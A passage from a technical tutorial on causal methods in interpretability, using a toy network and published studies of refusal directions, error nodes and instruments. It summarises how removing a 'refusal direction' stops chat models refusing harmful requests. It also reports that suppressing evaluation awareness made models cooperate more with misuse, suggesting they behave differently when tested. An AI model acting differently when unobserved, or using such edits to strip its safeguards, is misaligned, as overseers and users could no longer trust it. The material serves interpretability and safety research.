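- Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of prompts, which the researcher has to record beforehand.
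- Activation patching uses the value that the component had on a second prompt, the source.
- Steering adds a fixed amount c to the component's own value. If the component is a vector, c is a vector too.

Applying them to A on the eight kinds of prompt gives the following results.

| Intervention | New value of A | Average change in Y | Average absolute change in Y | Share of prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
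| None | A | – | – | 50% |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1 | 1 | 25% |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Patching from a random source | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 44% |
| Steering with c = 1 | A + 1 | +1 | 1 | 50% |

Mean ablation raises the score by 1 on the two prompts where A was 0, lowers it by 1 on the two where A was 2, and leaves it unchanged on the other four. The changes cancel, which is why setting A to its average appeared to do nothing. Mean ablation leaves the average output unchanged whenever the output changes by the same amount for each unit increase in a component's value, however large that amount is. The average absolute change avoids this problem, as does plotting the change for every prompt.

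None of these rows is *the* effect of A. Zero ablation is a natural choice if 0 means the component is off, but many activations have no such value. Mean ablation removes the information A carries about the prompt, but the mean may be a value that no prompt produces. For example, if V always equalled U, A would be 0 or 2 and mean ablation would set it to 1. Patching uses a value that did occur, but its result depends on the source. On the narrowly refused prompt U = 1, V = 0, W = 0, patching from a source with A = 0 turns the refusal into compliance, while patching from a source with A = 2 leaves the refusal unchanged.

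Steering changes A to A + c, which varies with U and V just as A does, so the arrows into A remain and the slope of Y on A among steered runs is still 4. The researcher avoids confounding only by comparing each steered run with an unsteered run on the same prompt, where U, V, W and B are identical.

Steering can also push a component far outside its usual range. With c = 7, the toy network refuses all eight prompts, but A is then between 7 and 9, whereas without steering it never exceeds 2. Within its usual range, A never makes the network refuse a prompt with U = 0. A strong steering result proves that the output depends on the component, but it is weak evidence of how much of the model's ordinary behaviour the component explains.

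### Total, direct and indirect effects

Patching compares two prompts, usually called clean and corrupted. Suppose that x is the clean prompt, x′ is the corrupted one, and M is the component. Y(x, M(x′)) is the output on the clean prompt when M has the value it takes on the corrupted one. Four quantities follow from this notation:

- The total effect of changing the prompt is Y(x) − Y(x′).
- The direct effect is Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′). The prompt changes, but M stays at its corrupted value, so all of this effect bypasses M.
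- The natural indirect effect is Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)). It is the loss from removing M's clean value while the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt. Researchers call this procedure noising.
- The pure indirect effect is Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′). It is the gain from restoring M's clean value while the rest runs on the corrupted prompt. This procedure is called denoising.

Removing a component and restoring it can give opposite answers about its effect. Suppose a separate network has two components and the output Y = A × C, where A and C are both 0 on the corrupted prompt and both 1 on the clean one. Restoring A alone gives 1 × 0 = 0, the same as the corrupted output, so A's pure indirect effect is 0. Removing A alone gives 0 × 1 = 0, a drop from 1, so A's natural indirect effect is 1, equal to the total effect. The same is true of C, so the two natural indirect effects add up to 2, twice the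 total effect.

If the output is 1 whenever at least one component is 1, the result is reversed. Restoring either component produces the full effect, and removing either one produces none.

The refusal score in the main toy network has no such discrepancy, because A and B contribute to it separately, but the decision to refuse has one. Suppose the clean prompt has U = 1, V = 0, W = 0, which the network refuses with a score of 7, and the corrupted prompt has all three bits at 0. Removing A's clean value on the clean prompt lowers the score to 6 and prevents the refusal. Restoring that value on the corrupted prompt raises the score from 0 to 1, and the network still does not refuse.

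### Interactions between components

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the discrepancy a name and measure it in language models. They define the interaction of a component with everything that bypasses it as

INT = Y(x) − Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) + Y(x′).

Adding and subtracting the definitions above gives two identities:

natural indirect effect = pure indirect effect + INT

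total effect = pure indirect effect + direct effect + INT.

For Y = A × C, the pure indirect effect of A and the direct effect are both 0 and INT is 1, so the whole effect is interaction. Pearl's original "natural indirect effect" is what Vaidvanathan and colleagues, following the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, call the "pure indirect effect", so two papers may use the same name for different experiments.

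They also prove that the interaction equals δ_M^T H̄ δ_B, where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the model's output with respect to the residual stream. The interaction is therefore small if the two prompts barely differ, and zero if the later layers respond linearly. Neither condition is safe to assume in a transformer, because the residual stream always carries information around the component and the later layers are nonlinear.

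To see how much this matters, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models by each kind of indirect effect. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.996) on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The correlation was 0.603 on a gender bias task and 0.513 on a task about which of two years is later.

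The fourth task was indirect object identification, in which a sentence names two people and repeats one of the names, and the model should continue with the other. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, the correlation was 0.919. When it replaced every name with a different one, so that none was repeated, the correlation fell to 0.509, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Some of the disagreement must come from heads with effects near zero, whose order means little.

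The results for individual heads show that important ones move too. In 2023, Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads for this task in GPT-2 small, partly by ablating whole groups of heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured these heads on 1,000 prompt pairs, using the difference between the model's scores for the correct and wrong names.

| Head | Role | Restoring (pure indirect effect) | Removing (natural indirect effect) | Interaction |
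|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | copies the correct name to the output | 2.575 (rank 1) | 0.294 (rank 12) | −2.281 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 (rank 19) | 1.082 (rank 2) | 1.062 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | helps to suppress the repeated name | −0.021 (rank 133) | 1.214 (rank 1) | 1.236 |

Removing a component is the default in current practice, but removal alone would rank the strongest name-copying head twelfth of 144. Restoring a component almost entirely misses the heads that detect repetition, because they do nothing useful on a prompt without a repeated name. Averages also hide differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the pure indirect effect varied between prompts by more than its average size.

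Components also interact when a researcher ablates several at once. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the score difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowers the score difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the output towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the score difference by 1.08. The sign of their contribution depends on which other heads are active, so a single number can't describe it.

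The general formula for removing a set of components has one interaction term for every subset of two or more, so n components have up to 2ⁿ − n − 1 interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues see no exact way to control for all of them in a large model. They recommend reporting interactions as findings in their own right, since a positive or negative value is a clue to a head's role.

This is sensible, but the clue is weaker than their first results suggest. Four heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled as backups have negative interactions, which looks like redundancy with the main name-copying heads. But three of the four have about the same effect whether or not the main heads are present, so a head's overall interaction doesn't show which other heads it interacts with. The signs were also easier to interpret in this case because earlier work had already established what most of the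 heads do.

Both procedures cut the arrows into the component, so the interactions are not due to confounding. Each procedure correctly measures what it defines, but running only one omits half of the comparison. The other half requires one more run for each pair of component and prompt. Networks built for testing interpretability methods rarely expose the problem. Of 129 transformers compiled from short programs, 99 had practically no interaction for any component.

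### Edits that move more than their target

The graph operation do(A := a) changes one node and leaves every other function alone. A real edit may not, particularly if the component is a direction in an activation vector rather than a single neuron. The readout of an activation x along a unit direction r is their inner product, r·x. To remove the direction, researchers subtract it in proportion to the readout:

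x′ = x − (r·x) r.

The new activation has a readout of 0 along r. But suppose that a second unit direction v carries another concept, and that r·v = 0.3. Take an activation that contains only the second concept, so that x = v. Its readout along r is 0.3, although the first concept is absent. Removing r gives x′ = v − 0.3r, and the readout along v becomes

v·x′ = 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91.

The edit cut the second concept by 9%, even though the concept it was meant to remove was absent. Steering affects the second concept more, because adding one unit of r raises the readout along v by 0.3. A behaviour that depends only on v would respond to both edits, and a researcher could easily attribute it to r.

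A researcher can remove r without changing the readout along v by subtracting a multiple of r − 0.3v instead of r. This may still change the readouts along other directions that overlap with r − 0.3v. Like setting the sum A + B, "set the readout to 0" does not define a single intervention until the researcher says what stays fixed.

Perpendicular directions avoid the overlap at the point of the edit, but not afterwards. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues tested this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) with two perpendicular directions that both affect refusal. Removing either one reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers. The causal graph therefore has an arrow from the readout of one direction in an early layer to the readout of the other in a later layer, even though the directions are perpendicular.

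Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' similarity to the other unchanged in every layer. They measured this at the last token of the prompt, so the measurement doesn't rule out influence through other token positions.

### The subspace patching illusion

An edit can produce a behaviour through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Lin and Liu describe a 2024 case from Makelov and colleagues. Patching what seemed to be the correct direction for a known feature changed the behaviour as expected, but so did activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace, so the successful patch did not show that the behaviour depended on the feature's direction.

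Adding two components, D and E, to the toy network reproduces the problem. D equals U, so it varies with the prompt, but nothing in the network depends on it. E is 0 on every prompt, but changing it would change the score, because Y = A + 3B + 4E. Neither component contributes to the network's ordinary behaviour.

In the recordings, the direction halfway between D and E has a readout of 0 when U = 0 and 1/√2 when U = 1, so it looks like a representation of U. Replacing the readout on a prompt with U = 0 with the readout from a prompt with U = 1 moves the pair (D, E) from (0, 0) to (½, ½). This activates E for the first time and raises the score by 2. The direction therefore appears to both represent U and control refusal. Moving the same distance from (0, 0) along a perpendicular direction, to (−½, ½), also raises the score by 2, as in the case that Lin and Liu describe.

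Patching D and E together exposes the mistake. On the source prompt their values are (1, 0), so copying both leaves the score unchanged. If patching one direction has a large effect but patching the whole subspace containing it has none, that is a strong sign that the single-direction patch has created a combination of values the network never produces.

An inert part is not enough reason to dismiss a direction, though. Any direction can be split into a part that later layers ignore and a part that they read, and features spread over many neurons will often have both. The example is an illusion because the part that they read is constant across the prompts. The edit does raise the score, but it is wrong to infer from this that the network uses the direction when nobody edits it.

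Lin and Liu call the relevant assumption pathway exclusivity, which means that the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits. They list two other assumptions for patching studies, that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways and that the metric reflects the property of interest. Setting a component closes the back-door paths, but it does not by itself support any of these assumptions.

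### Is refusal mediated by a single direction?

A well-known claim about refusal illustrates most of these points. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They found the direction in three steps:

1. Record the residual stream on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each token of the fixed template text that follows the instruction.
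2. For each layer and token, subtract the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. This gives one candidate direction per layer and token.
3. Try the candidates on separate prompts, and keep the one that best prevents refusals when removed and best causes them when added, while otherwise changing the model little.

Arditi and colleagues then tested the direction on new prompts. Without an intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but removing the direction at every layer and token position sharply reduced the refusals. Adding the direction at one layer made the models refuse harmless instructions as well. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga because the poses might cause strain. They concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

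These results are interventional and held up across many models, so they are much stronger evidence than a probe that only predicts refusal. But a component can pass both tests without being the only one involved. In the toy network, setting B to 0 stops all refusals, and adding 3 to B makes the network refuse every prompt, so B mediates refusal. Setting A to 0 also prevents half of the original refusals, so it would be false to say that B alone mediates refusal.

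Removing the direction at every layer and token intervenes jointly on thousands of nodes, so it can't show which layers or tokens are responsible for the effect. It also sets the readout to 0, which may not be its value on a harmless prompt. Patching the harmless value into runs on harmful prompts would come closer to measuring a natural indirect effect.

The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones, so the average difference between the two groups mixes the models' recognition of harm with their decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) separates the two by extracting a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction, before the template text. Steering along either this direction or the refusal direction could make Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, though the harmfulness direction was much less effective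 in Qwen2 and Llama 2. A steering experiment that measured only refusal would not have distinguished the two directions, but they had opposite effects on a second task designed to tell them apart.

### Evidence for several directions

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They trained a vector so that adding it causes refusal, removing it prevents refusal, and removing it on harmless prompts leaves the output almost unchanged. They then extended the method to several vectors at once and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. A cone contains every combination of its basis vectors with non-negative weights. Adding a direction sampled from a cone also caused refusal, and removing it prevented refusal, though both effects became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew.

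They also found several directions that are nearly representationally independent of each other and of the averaged direction. Each affects refusal more than a random vector does. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once had a larger effect, as expected if they act partly through separate pathways.

An optimiser that searches for effective directions might find a dormant one. Wollschläger and colleagues addressed this worry for one of their directions by showing that changes to the prompt's text can alter how strongly the direction appears in the activations. The input can therefore affect this direction, but the texts were also optimised, so it is less clear how much the direction varies on ordinary prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues also list as a limitation that they trained all the directions towards the same target responses.

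Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, returned to averaging but varied the reason for refusing. They used 11 sets of prompts, covering hate speech and crime but also incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. They computed a direction for each set in each of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

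Steering hid these differences. The test set contained 100 prompts the model should refuse and 100 benign ones, balanced so that the unsteered models refused half of each kind. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% on the prompts it should refuse and 93% on the benign ones. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused. Some directions produced moral judgements or legal disclaimers, and others produced statements that the model had no body or did not understand.

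Joad and colleagues call this a shared control knob, and their analysis with sparse autoencoders supports it, since a small core of learned features recurs across the 11 sets. But some of the similarity follows from the geometry. When two directions have an inner product of 0.5, a strong push along one is also a push of half that size along the other. The directions' effects also can't differ much when the push is strong enough that the model refuses almost everything, although Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at weaker settings.

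Removal distinguished between the directions much better. The figures below are the percentages of correctly refused prompts that the model stopped refusing after the edit.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety prompts | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Incomplete questions | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Wrongly refused benign prompts | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
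| Mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Joad and colleagues' own claim that removing the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse. They also look much weaker than Arditi and colleagues' results on the same Qwen and Llama models. Different test prompts may explain part of the gap, and each direction came from only 32 prompts of each kind.

The mixture in the last row is still a single direction, yet removing it eliminated most refusals in all three models. Different kinds of refusal therefore seem to share a large part without being identical. Joad and colleagues say that they use these interventions to test the relevance of the directions "rather than to establish causal mediation".

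*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) examines a direction for a compliant persona, which suppresses refusal when added. Its inner product with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, and the paper concludes that direct cancellation cannot explain the suppression. That conclusion also depends on the steering strength, which the inner products leave out. Adding 10 units of the persona direction would lower the refusal readout by 1.8 units in the Llama model and 2.8 in the Qwen model, which could be large or small compared with its normal value. If the effect runs from persona through refusal, it fits the claim of Arditi and colleagues, since a mediator can have many causes.

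A steering effect is weak evidence unless it is compared with the effect of a random vector of the same length, because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction can disturb a network. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), adding a harmfulness direction to Llama 3.1 8B initially reversed 23% of its judgements. When the researchers repeated the test with edits of equal length and a random direction for comparison, the harmfulness direction reversed none, so they based their causal claim on a Qwen model alone.

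The evidence supports the claim that the open chat models tested have a direction whose removal throughout the network prevents most refusals of harmful requests, and whose addition causes refusals of harmless ones. It does not show that refusal has only one direction, and the later work gives good reasons to reject that claim. It remains unclear for most of the 13 models whether the averaged direction represents harm, the decision to refuse or a blend of them. None of these studies covers the largest current models, and Joad and colleagues expressly make no claim about models of 70 billion parameters or more.

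### Steering against evaluation awareness

AI developers have begun to use steering in safety tests, where misreading the cause of a behaviour has practical consequences. A model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic researchers examined this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Learned features related to evaluations had become more active during the later stages of training. The researchers steered against these features, and against vectors made from contrasting statements, such as statements that a scenario is fictional and statements that it is real. The model then mentioned being tested less often, and its responses were sometimes more misaligned.

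Anthropic again used learned features and other interpretability methods in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The assessment, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, with limited effects on other evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the same pattern in that model. Steered Mythos Preview still behaved better than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

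The obvious explanation is that the model behaves well because it believes it is being tested, so it would cooperate with misuse more often in real use than the evaluations suggest. The Opus 4.6 assessment offers another explanation, that noticing a request looks like a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, which would work just as well on real requests. The two explanations correspond to different causal graphs. In the first, the steered representation tracks whether the situation is a test, and would be inactive in deployment. In the second, it tracks suspicious features of the request, which a real attempt at misuse would share.

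A vector that overlaps with a separate representation of harm would produce the same result, for the same reason that removing r weakened v. If the learned features miss part of the model's awareness, steering leaves that part in place. Mowshowitz notes that steering reduced the model's spoken awareness but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness.

Mowshowitz remarks that testing whether awareness is part of recognising misuse should not be hard. One test would steer the model on harmful requests from real use, after checking that it does not represent them as tests. If cooperation still rises, the vector is affecting something other than belief in a test. Measuring the readout along a harmfulness direction before and after steering would show whether the edit weakens the recognition of harm. Making the vector perpendicular to that direction would avoid the direct overlap, and the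 effect on behaviour should then persist if it depends on belief in a test.

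## Shared causes that the graph leaves out

*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) describes two genes that correlate equally strongly with a trait. Knocking out one weakens the trait because that gene is a cause of it, but knocking out the other changes nothing because it only shares a cause with the trait.

In genetics, such a shared cause may be something nobody can measure. In a neural network, a researcher with full access can record every activation, but the back-door criterion applies only to the nodes in the graph. A shared cause that is not one of those nodes is therefore hidden, even if its value is stored in the same file as the component's.

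Suppose a researcher draws a graph of the toy network that includes only V, A and Y. This graph has no back-door path, so it seems to require no adjustment, and the researcher would report the slope of 4 as A's effect, although the true effect is 1.

The standard notation for a hidden shared cause is a double-headed arrow. A ↔ Y means that something unspecified outside the graph affects both A and Y. The corrected graph is V → A → Y together with A ↔ Y. The double-headed arrow is a back-door path because it has an arrowhead at A. It has no middle node to hold fixed, so no adjustment set from this graph can satisfy the back-door criterion.

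D-separation works as before, except that a collider is now any node on a path where two arrowheads meet. A is a collider on the path V → A ↔ Y, so V and Y should be associated among prompts with the same A. They are associated in the recordings, where the average score when A = 1 is 8.5 if V = 0 and 2.5 if V = 1. Without the double-headed arrow, the graph would imply no difference between these averages. If a researcher has good reason to believe that V affects the score only through A and shares no cause with the score, they can conclude from this difference that A and Y have a hidden shared cause.

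### Where hidden shared causes come from

The most obvious missing shared cause is an earlier component that researchers left out of the graph. Interpretability researchers routinely omit components from attribution graphs, which show how learned features contributed to one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that most later work uses. It replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and write to all later ones. The full graphs can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. Their default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) follows the same procedure and keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the total influence on the output.

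Pruning does not make the remaining arrows wrong, because their weights come from the network's own weights on a fixed prompt, not from correlations across prompts. But choosing an adjustment set from the pruned graph would be a mistake, because a removed node can still affect two nodes that remain.

An autoencoder can also miss a cause. Lin and Liu note that claims about learned features assume that the autoencoder captures all causally relevant features and that no feature breaks down into simpler ones. If the autoencoder misses a feature, the graph has no node for it. If it merges two features, the merged node may be useless for adjustment. In the toy network, an autoencoder that merged U and V into a single feature U + V would leave the researcher with only a copy of A to hold fixed.

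*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) gives an example of how much a missing feature can change an explanation. In a 14-turn conversation from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot transcripts, the chatbot refused, then complied, then produced repetitive nonsense. Der and colleagues ran the transcript through another model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and traced the nonsense back using an autoencoder trained on that model's average activation over each turn. The trace led to a feature for jailbreak prompts, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. An ordinary autoencoder, trained on activations at single tokens, had no feature for adversarial prompts, and tracing the same output with it led to features for chemical compound names and the data format JSON. Der and colleagues chose both paths by hand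 and report only one such conversation, so the example does not show how often this happens.

Even two autoencoders of the same kind can differ in what they leave out. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measures how well the features from one training run can reproduce the attribution graph from another. With every feature available, the squared error was about 15% of the reference graph's squared size. Using only the features selected for a run's own graph made the match worse for every run tested, so the features below the cut-off had helped reproduce the reference graph.

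Attribution graphs also leave out attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token position reads from the others. Ameisen and colleagues hold these patterns fixed at their recorded values, which makes the contributions between features exactly linear. The graph therefore shows what information moved between positions but not why. When they gave a model the opening of an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", it correctly continued with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect it acted mainly by changing where the model attended. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) give the same warning about features that affect attention when presenting *circuit-tracer*, a software library for building these graphs. Attention patterns vary across prompts, and one pattern can change the input to many later features, which makes it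 a shared cause of them all.

The last source is the choice of prompts. Bridgeford, Caffo and colleagues (2025), in *How causal perspectives can inform problems in computational neuroscience*, discuss brain-imaging studies that pool scans from several sites. If one site recruits near a university and another near a retirement community, age affects both where someone is scanned and what the scan looks like. A refusal study has the same problem if its harmful prompts come from one collection and its harmless ones from another. The collections may differ in topic, length and format as well as harmfulness, and all of these can affect both the component and the output.

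### How much the error nodes carry

An error node is direct evidence that the learned features omit something. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation x as

x = Σ_i f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x),

where f_i(x) is the strength of feature i, v_i is its direction, b is a constant and ε(x) is the error. The features and the error are all functions of x, so everything that affects x is a potential shared cause of both.

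In the toy network, suppose a dictionary of features for the layer (A, B) contains A but misses B. The error node is then B, and the back-door path A ← U → error → Y runs through it. An attribution graph would not show this path, because its error nodes have no incoming arrows. This omission is harmless on a single prompt, where the error is a fixed vector. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that a model with these error terms added back matches the original only on the prompt they came from. Across prompts, the error varies together with the features, and anyone who applied d-separation to the graph as drawn would wrongly conclude that the error and the features are independent.

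Holding the error fixed would solve the problem in the toy network, where the error is a single number. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error is a vector of 3,584 numbers, and almost no two prompts have the same one.

The table shows how much of the activations each dictionary fails to reconstruct. The figure for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, comes from the 2024 preprint of *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The rows are only roughly comparable because the dictionaries reconstruct different activations and the studies do not all divide the error by the same quantity.

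| Source | Model | Not reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, preprint | Pythia-70M | 1–15% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | an 18-layer research model | 11.5% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Der and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 16.2% |

The errors' share of the influence on the output can be much larger. Ameisen and colleagues measure it with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at prompt tokens instead of error nodes. On a representative prompt for the 18-layer model, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. For transcoders trained separately on each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Error nodes were therefore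 the origin of 39% of the influence with the cross-layer transcoder and 63% with the per-layer transcoders.

The two scores differ because errors enter at every step. If 80% of each node's input is explained and a typical path has 2.3 steps, about 0.8^2.3 ≈ 0.60 of the influence should trace back to the prompt. With 78% and 3.7 steps, the result is about 0.40. The step counts are Ameisen and colleagues' averages for a different prompt, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation shows how a modest error per layer can account for most of the influence in a graph.

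Marks and colleagues also removed the error nodes from their circuits. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model, while removing the attention head and MLP error nodes did less damage. The severe disruption is weaker evidence of missing features than it may appear, because deleting part of the residual stream also gives later layers inputs they never normally receive.

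Some published graphs have no error nodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists token embeddings, active features and output scores as its nodes, and describes the result as a complete additive explanation. That would be true of the original model only if the transcoders reconstructed its MLPs perfectly. Even a small error node can contain an important cause, since B could make up a tiny part of a layer's activation and still dominate refusal if later layers weighted it heavily enough.

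### Training data

Within one trained network, training data is not a shared cause of the component and the behaviour, even though it shaped both. The weights it produced are the same on every prompt, so it cannot make the component and the behaviour vary together across prompts.

This changes when a study compares several models, or checkpoints saved at different stages of training. Suppose that at checkpoint t the toy network computes A = t(U + V) and Y = 3tB, with no arrow from A to Y. The average of A is t and the average score is 4.5t, so across checkpoints the average score rises by 4.5 for each unit increase in the average of A. They rise together because training strengthened both, even though A has no effect on Y. Anything else the model learned over the same period can therefore confound a plot of a component's strength against refusal rates during training.

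### The size of the bias

With U, W and B missing from the graph, the error in the slope can be worked out exactly. Since B = 2U + W, the refusal score is

Y = A + 3B = A + 6U + 3W.

The slope of Y on A is their covariance divided by the variance of A. Substituting for Y gives

slope = 1 + 6 × Cov(A, U)/Var(A) + 3 × Cov(A, W)/Var(A).

W is independent of A, so the last term is zero. The covariance of A and U is 1/4 and the variance of A is 1/2, so the slope of U on A is 0.5, and

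slope = 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4.

In general, the bias from a hidden shared cause is its effect on the behaviour that does not pass through the component, multiplied by the slope from regressing the cause on the component. W is also missing from the graph and has a large effect on the score, but it causes no bias because it is unrelated to A, so its slope is zero.

More recordings don't reduce this bias, which can also be negative. If U lowered the score by 2 through paths that bypass A, instead of raising it by 6, the bias would be −1 and the slope would be 0, even though A's effect is 1. The formula is exact only when the effects are linear and add up, so it applies to the refusal score but not to the decision to refuse.

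### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

A researcher who has not recorded U can't calculate the bias, but can ask how large it would need to be to account for the whole result. This is a sensitivity analysis. Suppose the hidden cause is a bit that equals 1 on half the prompts and has a slope of 0.5 on A, as U does. The observed slope of 4 then allows these possibilities:

| Hidden cause's effect on the score outside A | Bias | A's effect |
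|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |

To account for the whole result, the hidden cause would have to raise the score by 8 without going through A. The recordings can rule this out, because a bit with that effect would by itself give the score a variance of 8² × 1/4 = 16, and the recorded variance is 14.75.

A more general version uses correlations. If A has no effect on Y and a single hidden cause with linear effects produces the whole association, then the correlation between A and Y is the product of the hidden cause's correlations with A and with Y. Neither factor can exceed 1, so both must be at least as large as the observed correlation, which is 0.74 in the toy network. An evenly split bit can correlate with A by at most 0.71, so no such bit could produce the whole association.

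This argument is weaker in a real network, where the hidden cause does not have to be a single bit. The prompt determines the component, so some function of the prompt always has a correlation of 1 with it. The calculation therefore also requires a judgement about which causes are plausible. One way to judge this is to compare the hidden cause with causes in the graph. If it would have to be three times as strong as the strongest earlier component anyone has recorded, the result is fairly safe.

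But strong hidden causes are not rare. The learned features that Guo and colleagues studied had far smaller effects than the recorded slopes suggested, in part because other activations varied with them. In those models, a sensitivity analysis showing that only a very strong hidden cause could overturn a probe's slope would provide little reassurance.

### Instruments

Another approach is to find a source of variation in the component that has nothing to do with the hidden cause. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. It must meet three conditions:

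- it affects the component;
- it shares no cause with the behaviour;
- it affects the behaviour only through the component.

The component's effect is then the change in the behaviour when the instrument changes, divided by the accompanying change in the component. V meets all three conditions in the toy network. Moving from prompts with V = 0 to prompts with V = 1 raises the average of A from 0.5 to 1.5 and the average score from 5 to 6, so the effect is 1/1 = 1. The researcher can calculate this without recording U, W or B.

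The other two bits show what happens when a condition fails.

| Candidate | Change in average A | Change in average Y | Ratio | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| U | 1 | 7 | 7 | also affects Y through B |
| W | 0 | 3 | undefined | does not affect A |

The estimate also depends on the prompts. If V equalled U on three quarters of the prompts instead of half, the two bits would be correlated. Moving from V = 0 to V = 1 would then raise A by 1.5 and the score by 4.5, so the estimate would be 3.

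In a language model, V would have to be a property of the prompt that affects the output only through one component. Any word or phrase is unlikely to meet this condition, because the residual stream carries it past every component. When the instrument is weak, even a small violation can bias the estimate substantially. Suppose the true effect of A on the score is 1, and a property of the prompt raises A by only 0.1 but also adds 0.1 to the score directly. The score then rises by 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2/0.1 = 2, double the true effect.

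Random noise is a much better instrument. Suppose a coin flip sets N to +½ or −½, and the researcher adds N to A during the forward pass. N has no causes in the network, so it can't share one with Y. Changing N from −½ to +½ raises A by 1 and the score by 1, which again gives an effect of 1. The calculation has to use N itself, because A still contains U, and regressing the score on the noisy value of A would give a slope of 3.

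Adding noise is an intervention, so the last of the three conditions holds only if the edit changes nothing but A. Small noise has an advantage over setting A to a fixed value because it keeps A close to its ordinary range. But this method measures only the effect of small changes, which may be a poor guide to the effect of removing A altogether.

### The front-door criterion

Pearl's front-door criterion uses a mediator, a variable M through which A affects Y, instead of an instrument. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, state its three conditions:

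- M intercepts every directed path from A to Y;
- there is no open back-door path from A to M;
- A blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

If they hold, the effect of A on Y is identifiable even though A and Y have a hidden shared cause:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) Σ_a′ P(y | a′, m) P(a′).

The formula combines two simpler estimates. P(m | a) is the effect of A on M, which needs no adjustment because nothing confounds it. The inner sum is the effect of M on Y, adjusted for A. It runs over all values a′ of A, regardless of which value a the researcher wants to set.

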